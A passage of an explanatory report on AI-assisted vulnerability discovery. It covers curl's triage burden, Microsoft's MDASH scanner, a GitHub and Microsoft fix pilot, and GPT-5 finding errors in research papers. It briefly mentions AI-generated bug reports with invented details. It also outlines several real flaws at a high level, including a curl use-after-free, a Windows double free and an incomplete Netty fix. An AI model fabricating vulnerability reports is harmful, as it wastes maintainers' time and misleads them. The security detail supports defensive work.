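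Of the 45 findings in the batch, 41 described a real problem, so the precision was 91% for mistakes of any kind but 11% for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's earlier scan of Firefox had a similar gap. Stenberg judged the curl reports to be of high quality but thought they labelled far too many findings as vulnerabilities.

That label affects the workload. A maintainer can fix an ordinary bug when convenient or leave it, but if someone reports it as a vulnerability, the team has to decide whether an attacker could use it and how serious that would be. At four hours per finding, the 45 assessments would take 180 hours. That is 36 hours for each vulnerability, but only about four and a half for each real mistake.

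The 11% isn't directly comparable with April's 15% to 16%. The curl team had meanwhile raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability and now classes the more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Other researchers had also examined the code all year and had presumably found the easier problems already. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, in a collaboration with OpenAI, and listed 22 issues. Only one was confirmed as a vulnerability, and the rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

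Even the real bugs in the OSS Scanner batch were of limited value. Most were faults that nobody had run into, whereas users usually report a problem because curl did something they didn't expect. Eleven were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them, and he said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Why an accurate report can take longer to check

A maintainer can reject a fabricated report as soon as she finds one invented detail. When a report is accurate, the function exists and the reproducer works, so she has to answer harder questions, such as whether an attacker could create the conditions it describes, what he would gain, and whether any real program uses curl in this way. Stenberg writes in his slides that better reports take more time, although the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

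Many of the reports curl now receives involve strange combinations of settings. libcurl has 312 options, which form more than 48,000 pairs, and a model can keep trying combinations until one misbehaves. A reproducer proves that the combination fails, but not that anybody uses it. To judge that, the maintainers have to think about how other people's programs use libcurl, and most of those people never tell the project they use it.

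OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, has the same problem. According to the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine, its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Over 12 months, a little over 400 vulnerability reports led to 43 published vulnerabilities, or about 11%. The rejected reports took about as much expert attention as the confirmed ones, and sometimes more. It is often harder to show that a flaw can't be exploited, because an engineer has to rule out every route an attacker might take, whereas one working attack is enough to prove that it can.

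The formula for the cost of each confirmed error, which assumed that every check costs the same, therefore needs an adjustment. If a confirmed report costs *c*₁ to check and a rejected one *c*₀, each confirmed vulnerability costs

*c*₁ + *c*₀(1 − *p*)/*p*,

leaving out the cost of the scan. OpenSSL rejected about 8.3 reports for each one it confirmed. If both kinds took three hours, each published vulnerability would cost 28 hours of checking. If the rejected ones took six hours, it would cost 53.

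AI-written reports to curl add to the work of checking because they run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, even when the problem is simple. Stenberg says that in a good report, a person first explains the problem briefly and then attaches the rest.

The team can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities either. If curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the finder can appeal and somebody else can issue one. For each vulnerability it accepts, the project writes an advisory that includes the range of affected versions, so someone has to find out when the mistake first entered the code.

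### Several people, one bug

People who run the same model over the same code tend to find the same bugs. Stenberg sees very detailed duplicate reports that he doesn't think people could write independently.

Duplicate vulnerability reports became a serious problem for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Researchers sent their reports to a private mailing list so that attackers wouldn't learn about a flaw before the maintainers had fixed it, but this also meant researchers couldn't see what others had already sent. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Maintainers were spending their time directing people to fixes from weeks earlier.

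Precision doesn't measure the work that duplicate reports create. If four people report the same vulnerability, all four reports are correct, but three add nothing. Mozilla can compare findings from its own searches in one database before an engineer sees them, but the kernel's maintainers had to recognise duplicates among emails from strangers.

The Linux kernel project now requires people to treat any bug they find with AI as public. In its security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Secrecy then offers little protection, because an attacker can run the same tools. Researchers should still hold back the reproducer, which would make an attack easier, and give it privately to maintainers who ask for it.

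curl adopted a similar rule on 26 October. Researchers now report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker, and only more serious ones in private. Anyone can comment on a report or help with the fix. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hopes that more people will share it. Researchers can also look through the tracker before they send something in. The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix, which is why curl limits the practice to flaws that would do modest harm.

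### What the sender pays and what the maintainer pays

A person who sends a vulnerability report pays for a scan, spends a few minutes of effort, and may receive money or public credit, while the maintainer has to do the work of checking the report. Economists call a burden that one person's decision places on somebody else an externality.

If a project offers $250 for a minor vulnerability, as GitHub (2026) does in its public programme, and each report costs the sender a dollar to produce, the sender breaks even when one report in 250 is right. If the project's engineers spend four hours checking each report, at the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed, 250 reports cost the project $72,000 in labour. With the $250 bounty, the project spends $72,250 to find one minor vulnerability.

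If *R* is the reward and *s* is now the cost of producing one report, the sender gains whenever *pR* exceeds *s*. By the break-even rule, the report is worth having only if *pV* exceeds *s* + *c*, where *c* is the cost of the check. The sender doesn't take *c* into account, so even an honest sender can send too many reports.

The benefits also go to people other than those who check the findings. At the same hourly rate, checking the OSS Scanner batch would cost about $13,000, or $2,600 per vulnerability. That is very little for making libcurl safer, since Stenberg estimates that it runs in 30 billion installations. But the companies that use libcurl get it free, and a small team bears the cost of checking. A search can therefore be well worth its cost to the public and still exhaust the people who check its findings.

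curl isn't entirely a volunteer project, since Stenberg works on it full-time and a few maintainers sell support. Even so, he wrote in May that he was working more than ever before and that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his hours. Some people tell him to ignore AI-generated reports. He answers that this would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities, and that some of his customers have contracts for secure releases.

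### Making the sender do more

One response is to stop paying for reports. At curl, invented reports dwindled soon after the bounty ended, but the models were improving in the same months, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered. Google's experience suggests that it did. Google kept paying for reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products until 1 October 2026, when it stopped accepting them under its open-source reward programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. By then curl, which paid nothing, was receiving almost no invented reports. The comparison is loose, because the two programmes cover different code and may judge reports differently.

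Ending rewards hasn't reduced the number of reports curl receives, which is now higher than when it paid. It also takes money from researchers who did good work. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pays for vulnerabilities in open-source software, has paused its payouts too, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, relied on that fund and no longer offers rewards, but its team still has to triage the reports.

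Another response is to demand better evidence. GitHub said in May 2026 that a complete report must include a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. It welcomes the use of AI but expects researchers to verify the output before they submit it. This moves some of the checking to the sender, and honest senders can usually do this because models now build reproducers easily. GitHub is right to ask for proof of harm as well as proof of a fault, because the OSS Scanner findings came with reproducers and 80% were still ordinary bugs.

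A demonstration protects the recipient only if somebody runs it, as the fake debugger session showed. Somebody also has to read enough of each report to see whether it breaks the rules. Google asked for stronger proof in March, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), but still suspended that part of its programme six months later.

GitHub's queue was still growing in July, when the company began to limit reports. Researchers without a good record now get up to four submissions to establish one. Those who prove themselves, for example with one critical finding or four medium ones, can join an invitation-only programme that pays $1,000 to more than $30,000 per vulnerability. The public programme pays $250 to $10,000. A bad report now uses up one of a newcomer's few submissions, which gives newcomers a reason to check their reports first. But a newcomer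 with a real finding may give up or never try.

Established researchers have suffered too. Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, told Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He said he could no longer see himself sending original research to programmes that treat him like someone with no track record, even those he had contributed to for a decade.

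The kernel project asks reporters for even more, including a short plain-text report, a tested reproducer and a tested fix, under guidelines drafted by Willy Tarreau, one of its maintainers. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, also discourages reports about code that nobody has touched for over a year and only one person maintains, because such code probably has almost no users left. Torvalds wants people to write a patch to add something to the AI's output. At curl, some of the patches that came with the OSS Scanner findings were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix.

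### Paying for the checking

The security company Aisle has taken on more of the work. Over about a year, its engineers used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person. Skilled people at Aisle backed up the findings, and its employees also contributed several dozen code changes. Stenberg has only praise for the arrangement. The curl team still has to assess each finding, but it deals with one partner that it knows and that has good reason to protect its reputation.

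Money for maintainers is scarcer. In March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives at the Linux Foundation, according to ITPro. At the $150,000 salary that Contrast Security assumed, that would pay about 83 engineers for a year to cover all of open source. When Stenberg wrote his June update, two companies had recently begun to sponsor curl at $1,000 a month each. At the same salary, one of those sponsorships would pay for 167 hours of an engineer's time a year, enough to check one report a day for about six weeks if each took four hours.

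In July the curl maintainers tested commercial users' willingness to pay by accepting no vulnerability reports, except that paying customers kept their support. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that nobody new signed up, and concludes that companies weren't worried. Companies may also have expected the work to get done whether they paid or not. Economists call this free riding, and Zorz (2026) describes it in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* as the normal pattern in open source. OpenSSL's account suggests public funding as a way around it. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has funded the OpenSSL Foundation on the grounds that the whole economy depends on such software.

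The maintainers felt relieved within days of starting the break. They went back to reviewing new features and improving documentation, which vulnerability reports had left them little time for. Stenberg knew of no harm from the break, although an attack during that month could have gone unnoticed.

Companies could also pay for tools. Jamie Thomas, an IBM executive, has proposed giving maintainers AI systems that filter out duplicate and bogus reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Matching duplicates seems to suit a model, because a maintainer can quickly compare the two reports it pairs. Deciding which flaws matter is much harder to delegate. Stenberg finds that models are still poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though he says human reporters are too.

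### The bugs were already there

Stenberg has complained about the flood of reports as much as anyone, but he also gives the best reply to such complaints. One of his slides reads "These bugs already existed", and on the next he adds that fixing bugs is good. The models revealed vulnerabilities that were already in curl, so the team could remove them.

The strongest evidence for this came from OSS Scanner. On 15 September, weeks before curl signed up for the service, an Anthropic employee used it to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. When a malicious server breaks off an upload in a certain way, curl keeps using memory it has already released, and in the worst case it runs code from the server.

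Such an attack would need an upload of roughly the right size and a particular arrangement of memory, so a crash is more likely. The team still rated the flaw high, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. A project that ignored AI-generated reports would have missed the flaw, but the team confirmed the report within hours, brought its next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on 14 October, together with fixes for 21 less serious flaws.

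But finding a vulnerability makes users safer only once they have installed the fix, and the maintainers' backlog gives attackers more time. Stenberg also notes in his slides that new findings in curl tend to be less serious than earlier ones. If that continues, a typical finding will be worth less but take just as much work to check, so curl will need higher precision for the checking to be worthwhile.

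## From finding to fix: DARPA's competition and the GitHub and Microsoft pilot

A confirmed vulnerability remains a danger until somebody writes a patch, the project releases it and users install it. Models can now both find flaws and write patches, which could reduce maintainers' work, but a patch is harder to check than the finding behind it. In a pilot they published in November 2026, GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, had their own staff check each finding and work out a fix before any maintainer saw a report. By mid-November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws reported to them, but only 14 of the fixes had appeared in a release.

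### Why a patch is harder to check

An engineer can confirm a crash with one input that causes it. To confirm a patch, she has to show that no input still causes the crash, that the program still does everything else it should, and that the new code introduces no new flaw. These are claims about every possible input, and tests try only some inputs. OpenSSL's engineers have the same difficulty when they must show that nobody can exploit a reported flaw.

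In October 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. In its summary of the guide, OpenSSF (2026) warns that AI-written patches frequently treat a symptom and leave the cause, break neighbouring features, or make the program less secure in some subtle way.

Patches had these problems before AI wrote any of them. On Windows computers, Netty, a Java library for network programs, used to look for a file that normally doesn't exist. An attacker who could create that file could crash the application by making the file very large. The maintainers fixed a flaw of this kind, but according to a February 2025 advisory in CIRCL's vulnerability database, the fix was incomplete because it didn't count null bytes (bytes with the value zero). The fix could therefore pass a test with a huge file of ordinary text even though an attacker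 could still crash the application by filling the file with null bytes.

Whether an AI-written patch saves time depends on how often it is right. Suppose a maintainer needs time *h* to write a patch herself and time *d* to review one from a model, and a share *q* of the model's patches are correct. If she reviews the model's patch first and writes her own whenever it is wrong, she spends on average

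*d* + (1 − *q*)*h*.

This is less than *h* when *q* exceeds *d*/*h*. If writing a patch takes two hours and reviewing one takes 30 minutes, the model saves her time when more than a quarter of its patches are correct.

That assumes she catches every wrong patch. If she misses a share *m* of them, and each one she misses later costs *H*, the average becomes

*d* + (1 − *q*)[(1 − *m*)*h* + *mH*].

Suppose she misses one wrong patch in ten, and each missed patch leads to 40 hours of emergency work once somebody discovers the hole. The model's patches would then have to be right 74% of the time, up from 25%, before they save any work. One wrong patch sent to curl, for example, would have put a vulnerability into correct code.

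### From DARPA's competition to Microsoft's scanner

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help, and held the final in August 2025. The winner, Team Atlanta, built a system that found and patched real bugs in complex open-source projects, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*. Several members then moved to Microsoft, including the team's leader, Taesoo Kim, a professor on leave from Georgia Tech. They had learned that a model needs a great deal of engineering around it before it can audit code as well as a professional.

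Microsoft developed a harness codenamed MDASH, for "multi-model agentic scanning harness". It runs more than 100 agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools. Mozilla relies on a failing test to reject false positives, whereas MDASH uses models to generate arguments for and against each finding before it attempts a test.

MDASH first indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in. Auditor agents that specialise in particular kinds of flaw then read the parts of the code that look likely to contain them. They pass on each suspected flaw with a hypothesis and the evidence for it.

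Next, a separate group of agents debates whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. Microsoft uses a leading model for the hardest reasoning, smaller and cheaper models for much of the debating, and a second leading model for an independent view. If a debater tries to refute a finding and can't, the system treats the finding as more credible. OpenSSF also recommends using separate agents to find flaws and to judge them, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real flaws.

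MDASH then merges findings that describe the same flaw, for example when one patch would fix both. Finally, if a test can demonstrate that kind of bug, MDASH tries to build and run an input that triggers it. For C and C++, it uses AddressSanitizer, as Mozilla does.

One flaw MDASH found was in the Windows service that sets up encrypted connections for VPNs. When the service copied its record of an incoming message, it copied the address of a block of memory but not the block itself. Two parts of the program then had the same address, and each released the block. An attacker could trigger this with two network packets and no password, and might then run code with some of the highest privileges in Windows.

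The mistake spanned six files, so an auditor reading only one of them would have missed it. The best evidence of it was another place in the same code where programmers had copied such a record correctly.

A careless patch for this flaw could delete the second release. That patch would pass a test that checks only for a double release, but the program would still read the block after releasing it. A sound patch gives each part its own copy of the block.

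### Microsoft's tests of MDASH

Microsoft ran and published three tests of how many known flaws MDASH finds in Windows code and in a practice driver, a small program of the kind that lets Windows control a device.

| Code tested | Known flaws | Found by MDASH |
|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive, a practice driver with planted flaws | 21 | 21 |
| Windows logging component (clfs.sys), past cases | 28 | 27 |
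| Windows networking component (tcpip.sys), past cases | 7 | 7 |

Microsoft uses StorageDrive when it interviews security researchers and has never published the code, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. MDASH also reported no false positives in that run. But StorageDrive is a sample driver with deliberately planted flaws, so it may be easier to search than working Windows code.

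For the other two tests, MDASH searched old versions of Windows components for flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years. These tests are closer to real work, but the results may overstate the tool's ability. The source code is private, but Microsoft announces the vulnerabilities it fixes, and the models' training data may have included some of these announcements. Microsoft also drew on past vulnerabilities and their patches when it designed the agents. For the logging component, its engineers wrote an extension that builds the special log files needed to trigger a flaw, which they partly credit for the 96% recall.

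The networking test also covers only seven flaws. A scanner that finds 65% of such flaws would find all seven about one time in 20. Microsoft cautions that the results for past cases don't predict what share of future flaws MDASH will find. Those results also cover only flaws that somebody had already found, so they don't measure how many MDASH and everyone else have missed.

In May 2026, Microsoft announced 16 new Windows vulnerabilities, four of them critical, that its engineers had found with MDASH. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that the company did not disclose how many candidate findings it started with or a general false-positive rate. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate the precision or the cost of each confirmed vulnerability.

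CyberGym is a public benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in open-source software. The system under test receives the code and a general description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it, which is easier than searching code with no hint. MDASH scored 88.45% at first and 96.5% after Microsoft rebuilt the pipeline. Microsoft's later account, *Beyond the benchmark*, is more informative because it traces the 52 remaining failures to the stage where each occurred.

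| Stage | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 8 | The auditors missed the flaw |
| Debate | 10 | The debaters rejected a real flaw as a false positive |
| Proof | 34 | MDASH could not build a working test |

The ten debate failures show that filtering can discard real flaws. A vague report can mislead an AI reviewer as well as waste a maintainer's time. In one case, the auditor had found a real flaw but wrote only that there would be a risk if any clean-up code released a certain block of memory. The debaters found no such code and rejected the finding. When Microsoft repeated the search with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, the model identified the line and the function that released the block, which the debaters could check.

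Some of the flaws behind the 34 proof failures were in programs that read complicated files such as fonts, PDFs and video, where it is hard to build an input that the program accepts and that also reaches the faulty line. A team that looks only at findings with a working test would never see these flaws. Mozilla's method keeps false positives very low, but it probably misses some real vulnerabilities in the same way.

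Microsoft also tried to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, which was not possible with Mozilla's figures. It kept the same models while rebuilding the pipeline, so the improvement from 88.45% to 96.5% should be due to the harness. It then ran newer models on the 52 failures. They solved 19 to 23 of them, depending on the combination, which would raise the overall score to about 98% if nothing else got worse.

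The harness therefore added about eight percentage points and the newer models less than two, but the newer models had only 3.5 points left to gain, all on the hardest cases. The 96.5% also counts any crash as a success, even one caused by a different flaw from the one described. If the earlier score was stricter, part of the improvement comes from the looser criterion. None of these experiments tested whether the system could write a correct patch.

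### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

In the November pilot, the scanner's findings went through people before reaching the maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

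Microsoft's MAI Cyber model did the first scan, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific fix. The maintainers received a private report only after these steps, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the pilot.

Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than 5% of the raw findings became reports. The discarded findings included duplicates of real flaws as well as false positives, so this percentage doesn't measure the scanner's precision. An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. Reading 2,000 raw findings at 30 minutes each would have taken the six projects 1,000 hours.

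The researchers spent an average of about two days on each project. If that means two days of one person's time, each report took roughly an hour. If all seven researchers worked for two days on every project, each report took nearly seven hours. At $72 an hour, the rate Contrast Security assumed, checking each report cost Microsoft somewhere between $70 and $490.

By 15 November, the 99 reports had got this far:

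| Status | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and released | 14 | 14% |
| Fixed but not yet released | 41 | 41% |
| Not fixed | 44 | 44% |

Maintainers had therefore judged at least 55 of the reports (56%) worth fixing. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 44 unfixed reports may still have been waiting rather than rejected. Some of the 55 may have been ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, as most of the OSS Scanner findings at curl were.

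The six projects are not typical. All had received money from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, and people download their software more than 20 billion times a month. A small project with one overworked volunteer might leave a larger share of reports unfixed, even if the reports were good.

Paying for this kind of checking on a larger scale looks feasible. At the same pace, checking 1,000 projects once would cost between $1.2 million and $8 million in labour, less than the $12.5 million that AI companies pledged to open-source security in March. But the projects would still have to make the repairs. A Netty maintainer quoted by 商傳媒 said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

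### How fast maintainers decide

GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, has tested an agent that does more of the repair work. *Repo Assist* (Syme, 2026) describes an agent that sorts issues (the bugs and requests on a project's public list), answers questions and proposes fixes. It submits each fix as a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when a maintainer merges it.

GitHub Next ran such an agent on 13 open-source projects, many of them largely dormant. Syme reports in *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance* that the projects closed 578 issues. The median project closed issues eight times as fast as before and merged pull requests ten times as fast. How quickly the human maintainers decided to act mattered most.

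The multiples look large partly because dormant projects have so little activity to begin with. A project that went from one closed issue a month to eight would match the median. Speed also doesn't show that the changes were right, because maintainers can close issues without fixing anything, and those who approve changes quickly may be reading them less carefully. Still, the agent could supply proposals faster than people accepted them, so a faster agent would have made little difference to projects whose maintainers were slow to decide.

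Maintainers also leave simple fixes waiting. Before language models wrote many patches, a security researcher sent 1,596 automatically generated pull requests to projects that downloaded software components over unencrypted connections. The fix was usually to change "http" to "https" in an address. Maintainers merged or accepted only about 40% of the pull requests, according to *Scaling the Security Researcher* (Leitschuh, 2022). Some of the rest probably went to abandoned projects.

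### Known flaws that are still open

When findings outpace decisions, a list of known but unrepaired flaws builds up. Queueing theory gives its length. If a team confirms flaws at a steady rate *λ* and each takes an average time *W* to repair, the number open at any moment is

*L* = *λW*.

A project that confirms ten vulnerabilities a month and takes three months to get each fix to users has 30 open at any time. If a better scanner doubles the number confirmed and the delay stays the same, the project has 60 open. If the team confirms vulnerabilities faster than it can get fixes to users, the delay and the number open both keep growing.

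Cheaper scans will add to these lists. Microsoft expects its newest security model to cut the cost of a scan by about half, and hopes this will bring US government agencies closer to scanning all their code, according to MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner*. Agencies now have to choose what to scan because they can't scan everything, and if that changes, they will have to choose what to repair.

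By mid-May 2026, Microsoft itself was using Claude Mythos Preview to find bugs faster than it could patch them. Anthropic had given Microsoft and other selected organisations early access to the model. In April alone, it found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within organisations. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* takes these numbers from a recorded staff meeting, at which a manager begged teams to clear their April bugs. He expected the rest of the world to have caught up by the end of May.

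Microsoft repaired critical and important flaws first and planned to deal with moderate ones later. The internal documents that ProPublica reviewed don't mention low-severity flaws. Most companies triage by severity, which makes sense if each flaw does harm on its own. But Mythos can combine several flaws into one attack, so a minor flaw left unfixed for months may provide the missing step.

The flaws existed before anyone searched for them, so the extra danger comes from information about them spreading before the fix does. A list of unfixed flaws can leak, a public patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, and a researcher may publish too early.

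In June 2026, a pseudonymous researcher began publishing working attacks on open-source software without telling the maintainers first, and soon had published more than 30. The researcher claimed to have automated the search with OpenAI's models. One attack targeted libssh2, a library for making secure connections to other computers. Its maintainers had added a fix to their development version but had not yet released it when a security analyst reported that attackers were already using the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*. The 41 fixed but unreleased flaws in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot were at the same stage, but they had been reported privately.

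Even well-funded teams can take weeks to repair a flaw. Google's Project Zero, which looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, reported flaws in Pixel phones to Google's Android team in November 2025. The patch came 71 days later, within the usual 90-day limit, according to the May edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

A quick patch doesn't help users who can't install it quickly. On 17 November 2026, the research firm Calif disclosed a serious flaw in Java early, because the details had leaked. Oracle and the OpenJDK project, which maintain Java, released fixes that afternoon. But the flaw is in the runtime, the software that runs Java programs, and companies have to replace every copy of it. Many of those copies are inside container images, which package an application with the software it needs. Tools that look for vulnerable libraries won't find these copies,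 as the November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains.

IBM and Red Hat are trying to shorten this last delay. Many companies run old versions of open-source libraries because an upgrade might break their applications. The two firms' Lightwell programme backports each fix, meaning it rewrites the fix to work with the old version, so customers can install it without upgrading. Everyone outside the programme must wait for the original project to publish its own fix.

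### A count that outsiders cannot check

IBM and Red Hat say Lightwell has found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used Java libraries. They have not named the libraries, given CVE numbers or severity ratings, or said over what period they found the flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026).

The number may well be accurate, but it is weak evidence. Readers can't tell whether the 400 are mostly serious or mostly trivial, or how many false positives the engineers rejected to find them. They also can't test whether the fixes work. At curl, the maintainers' review reduced 45 claimed vulnerabilities to five, and outsiders can't know whether a similar review would shrink Lightwell's total.

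IBM and Red Hat have good reason to hold back names and details while users are still exposed. But they could publish totals by severity, the number of findings they rejected and the number of fixes that the original projects accepted, without helping an attacker much. Mozilla's figures are better evidence because it published severity ratings and some of the bug reports, and readers could compare its totals with its security advisories.

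### The OpenSSF guide

OpenSSF wrote its guide for developers who want to search their own code and for researchers who want to help them. It avoids recommending particular products because they change quickly. It first advises starting simply, with a short prompt, a reasonably good model and a hint about where to look. Mozilla gave developers much the same advice.

The guide recommends running a model several times, because each run finds different flaws, and continuing until further runs find nothing useful. The break-even rule helps decide when to stop. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each run has a 50% chance of finding each flaw and produces ten new false positives. On average, the first run finds five flaws, the second adds 2.5 and the third adds 1.25. The precision of the new findings falls from 33% to 20% and then to 11%. If checking a finding costs $36 and a confirmed flaw is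 worth $200, the break-even precision is 18%, so the team should stop after two runs. If a flaw is worth $5,000, the team should continue for several more.

An agent that runs code can do damage, so the guide advises developers to isolate it from other systems, require a person's approval for risky actions and have a way to shut it down. It also recommends preparing before the search, for instance by writing down which attackers and attacks the software should withstand. This could reduce arguments later, since maintainers often spend the most time deciding whether a bug counts as a vulnerability.

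OpenSSF requires both automated tests and review by another person before anyone merges an AI-written patch. It advises developers to write a permanent test for every vulnerability they repair, or a rule that a scanning tool can apply to the whole program. Checking every later patch for that flaw automatically then takes almost no effort, so reviewers can spend their time on mistakes that no test covers yet.

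## Published research papers: errors that have a right answer

A programmer can check many claims about code by running it. Most research papers contain nothing to run, so a person has to check a reported mistake by redoing a calculation, following a proof or comparing a sentence with a table. This is easiest when the point in question is either right or wrong. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes of this kind in 2,500 published papers about AI. They checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 83%.

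### The checker and what it found

The papers came from ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and from the journal TMLR. All had passed peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and advise whether to publish it.

The checker first uses a GPT-5 call to read the paper and list possible mistakes. A second call re-examines each one, drops those it judges false, and marks as substantive those that could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. The instructions exclude opinions about novelty, experimental design and writing quality. That leaves wrong formulas, faulty steps in proofs, miscalculations, tables that contradict the text, and references to the wrong figure.

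GPT-5 produced an average of 4.66 findings per paper, with at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Just over half of the findings concerned mathematics. Scanning cost less than $0.50 per paper, or less than $1,250 for the whole collection. Checking the roughly 11,650 findings would cost about $140,000 if each took a person ten minutes at $72 an hour.

Bianchi and colleagues checked the 316 errors that the model reported in 60 papers, and 263 were real. Many of the false positives came from the software that converted the PDFs to text. In one case it dropped a square-root sign, so the model flagged a formula that was correct in the original. Reviewers could usually recognise a conversion error from the model's explanation, so they could dismiss those findings quickly. In another false positive, the model flagged the letter *Z* as the wrong name for a probability vector, probably because other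 papers use different letters, even though the paper had defined it that way.

The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes and returned "No immediate fix" for the other 33. Reviewers judged 157 of the fixes correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes and 65% of the confirmed mistakes, but the abstract gives 75.8% as the share of mistakes fixed correctly.

### A mistake that a calculator can confirm

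One of the published examples comes from the appendix of a 2021 paper on federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays on many separate devices. The paper used the logistic loss, a common measure of how far a prediction is from the right answer:

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−*μ*)).

Training a model requires the derivative of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as *μ* changes. The paper gave it as −*μ*/(1 + e^*μ*). GPT-5 reported that the numerator should be −1.

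The derivative of log *u* is the derivative of *u* divided by *u*. Here *u* is 1 + e^(−*μ*), whose derivative is −e^(−*μ*). Dividing one by the other, then multiplying top and bottom by e^*μ*, gives

−1/(1 + e^*μ*),

as GPT-5 claimed.

A reader can check this with a calculator, without using calculus. At *μ* = 0, the paper's formula gives a slope of zero and GPT-5's gives −0.5. The loss is 0.693 at *μ* = 0 and 0.644 at *μ* = 0.1, so it falls by 0.049 over a step of 0.1. That is a slope of about −0.49, close to GPT-5's value, so the paper's formula is wrong. The calculation doesn't show whether the experiments also used the wrong formula or the error is only in the appendix.

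Other mistakes with a right answer took far more work to confirm. GPT-5 flagged a step in the proof of a theorem about graph neural networks, which process data in the form of linked points. The reviewer confirmed the mistake by constructing two different graphs that the method could not distinguish, which showed that the theorem was false. In a paper on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Looking only for objective mistakes avoids arguments about taste, but checking them may still take an expert, and only someone with the right mathematical training could have judged these two.

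### How many mistakes a paper contains

Multiplying findings by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimate of how many mistakes an average paper contains:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5.

The 60% recall comes from a separate test. Bianchi and colleagues took five of their own papers, made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy, 90 in all. They ran the checker three times on each copy, and it found 60% of the planted mistakes on average.

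Both percentages are less certain than they look. All 60 papers in the precision test had at least one finding that GPT-5 marked as substantive, compared with only about 27% of the full collection. The other papers may contain fewer mistakes, and precision tends to be lower on material with fewer mistakes. If precision were 60% for those papers, the estimate would fall from 6.5 to 5.2 mistakes per paper.

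The people who judged the findings had also built the checker, so they had an interest in a high score. A confident explanation from GPT-5 may also have swayed them when a finding was hard to assess. Judging by outside experts would be a better test, especially if the findings included some invented ones to see how many the experts accepted.

The recall figure could be further off, because natural mistakes are probably harder to find than planted ones. Natural mistakes in published papers had already escaped the authors and the peer reviewers, whereas nobody had tried to catch the planted ones. If GPT-5 finds only 30% of the natural mistakes, the average paper contains about 13. The mix of planted mistakes hardly matters, since recall would be 62% if each category had the same share as it does among GPT-5's findings.

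A range of 5 to 13 reflects the uncertainty better than the single figure of 6.5. Most of these mistakes are small, such as a misprinted formula or a wrong figure number. Reviewers called 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive and GPT-5 called 76 substantive, but only 62 were called substantive by both. The share of substantive mistakes is probably lower in an ordinary paper, since the test used papers in which GPT-5 had already marked at least one.

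### Whether mistakes are becoming more common

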